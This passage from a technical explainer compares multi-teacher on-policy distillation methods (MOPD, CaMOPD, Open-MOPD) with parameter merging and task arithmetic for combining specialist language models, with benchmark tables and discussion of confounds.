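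A poorly matched teacher can cause far more damage. In *MOPD* (2026), Ma, Wei and colleagues took a mathematics teacher trained from the same starting model as the student and replaced it with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. The student's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 51.5% to 45.6% when training scored only the tokens the student had written. When training instead compared the most likely tokens at each position, accuracy fell from 51.8% to 0.9%. The student's software-engineering score rose by a point, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the collapse in mathematics.

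These results suggest testing every teacher on every protected quality, including those outside its assigned domain. The experiments by Li and colleagues used small models and only two teachers at a time, so they don't show how strong these effects are with ten or more.

### When teachers pull in opposite directions

A specialist model often loses general abilities while it learns its domain. In *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried to restore these abilities without losing the specialist skill. They trained Qwen3-4B for role-play, then used the original model as the general teacher and the role-play specialist as the domain teacher. The original model's training data were unavailable, so they used public prompts instead.

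The gradients from the two teachers mostly pointed in opposing directions, which is unsurprising because one teacher represents the model before specialisation and the other the model after it. A second problem was that prompts on which the student already agreed with its teacher diluted the signal from the rest. Their method, CaMOPD, makes two main changes:

- It alternates three updates for general ability with one for role-play, instead of averaging both into every update.
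- It keeps the responses on which student and teacher differ most.

| Model | General average | Creative writing | Role-play average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.39 | 65.80 | 30.92 |
| Role-play specialist | 30.88 | 4.20 | 41.08 |
| Ordinary multi-teacher distillation | 43.78 | 13.70 | 42.86 |
| CaMOPD | 49.07 | 33.30 | 45.00 |

CaMOPD recovered about 81% of the drop in the general average caused by specialisation, compared with 57% for ordinary distillation, and role-play improved too. But it recovered less than half of the loss in creative writing, one of the nine tests in that average. By default, CaMOPD also doubles the strength of the general teacher's feedback, so we can't tell from these scores alone how much of the gain comes from separating the updates.

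Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a medical model. Specialisation had lowered its score on IFEval, another test of instruction following, from 84.7 to 49.0. After ordinary distillation, the score was 48.1.

### Short answers get little of the training

Gao and colleagues looked for conflict between their mathematics, code and instruction-following teachers and found little. They had all three teachers score the same tokens and compared the highest probability with the lowest. The highest was only about 13% greater than the lowest on average, and more than 2.7 times the lowest for 0.62% of tokens. Removing the tokens with the most disagreement made the student slightly worse. All three teachers came from the same fine-tuned model, which may be why they agreed more than a specialist and its original model would.

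Even so, ordinary multi-teacher distillation recovered only 35.6% of the specialists' gains. Instruction following did worst, scoring 6.2 points lower than in a student that had learned from the instruction-following teacher alone.

The main cause was response length. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the total, but their responses averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and code. Since every token counted equally, instruction following received just 0.99% of the training signal. (NVIDIA met a similar problem while fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super on examples, where long outputs dominated until the developers gave every conversation equal weight.)

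Gao and colleagues made three changes:

- **Balance the token shares.** Each instruction-following token gets a weight of about 33, and each mathematics or code token about 0.7, so every domain has a third of the total.
- **Follow the gap.** A domain gets more weight while the student is still far from its teacher. When the researchers reversed this rule, training collapsed at step 74.
- **Refresh the scores.** When several updates use the same batch of responses, the student's probabilities go out of date, so the method recalculates them before each update.

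The first change raised the average by 1.17 points, although mathematics lost 0.7 points while instruction following gained 3.9. The second change raised the average by another 0.72 points. The full method, Open-MOPD, reached an average of 31.24 and achieved 83.4% of the specialists' gains.

The three changes produced only part of the improvement from 35.6% to 83.4%, because the final run also used larger batches and four updates per batch instead of one. Ordinary distillation under those settings averages 29.28, a recovery of about 54%. The three changes account for the rise from 54% to 83%, which is still a large gain, but the researchers have shown it on only one student model.

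### Merging the weights

A cheaper way to combine specialists is to merge their parameters directly. If they all started from the same model, the developer can calculate how each one's parameters changed and add a fraction of every change back to the starting model:

merged = start + λ × (change₁ + change₂ + change₃)

With three specialists, setting λ = 1/3 averages their parameters, which shrinks each specialist's changes to a third of their size. Task arithmetic allows a larger λ, which preserves more of each change but risks the changes interfering with one another. Neither method needs further training, though choosing λ requires tests.

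Gao and colleagues compared these methods with the others on SmolLM3:

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Average | Gains recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 | 0% |
| Three separate specialists | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 | 100% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 | 49.3% |
| Plain average of parameters | 19.95 | 19.79 | 43.86 | 27.87 | 32.9% |
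| Task arithmetic | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 30.46 | 71.7% |
| Ordinary multi-teacher distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 | 35.6% |
| Open-MOPD | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 | 83.4% |
| RFT | 23.44 | 19.21 | 36.87 | 26.51 | 12.6% |

Task arithmetic beat both joint training and ordinary distillation, and it outscored the code specialist on code. It was weakest at instruction following, where it scored 4.5 points below the instruction-following specialist. Open-MOPD reduced that gap to 1.5 points but required another round of training. A developer who already has specialists could therefore try merging them first and distil only if the remaining losses matter.

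The last row is a baseline labelled RFT, which usually means fine-tuning on sampled answers that pass a check. It raised the average by 0.84 points, but instruction following fell 4.6 points below the starting model.
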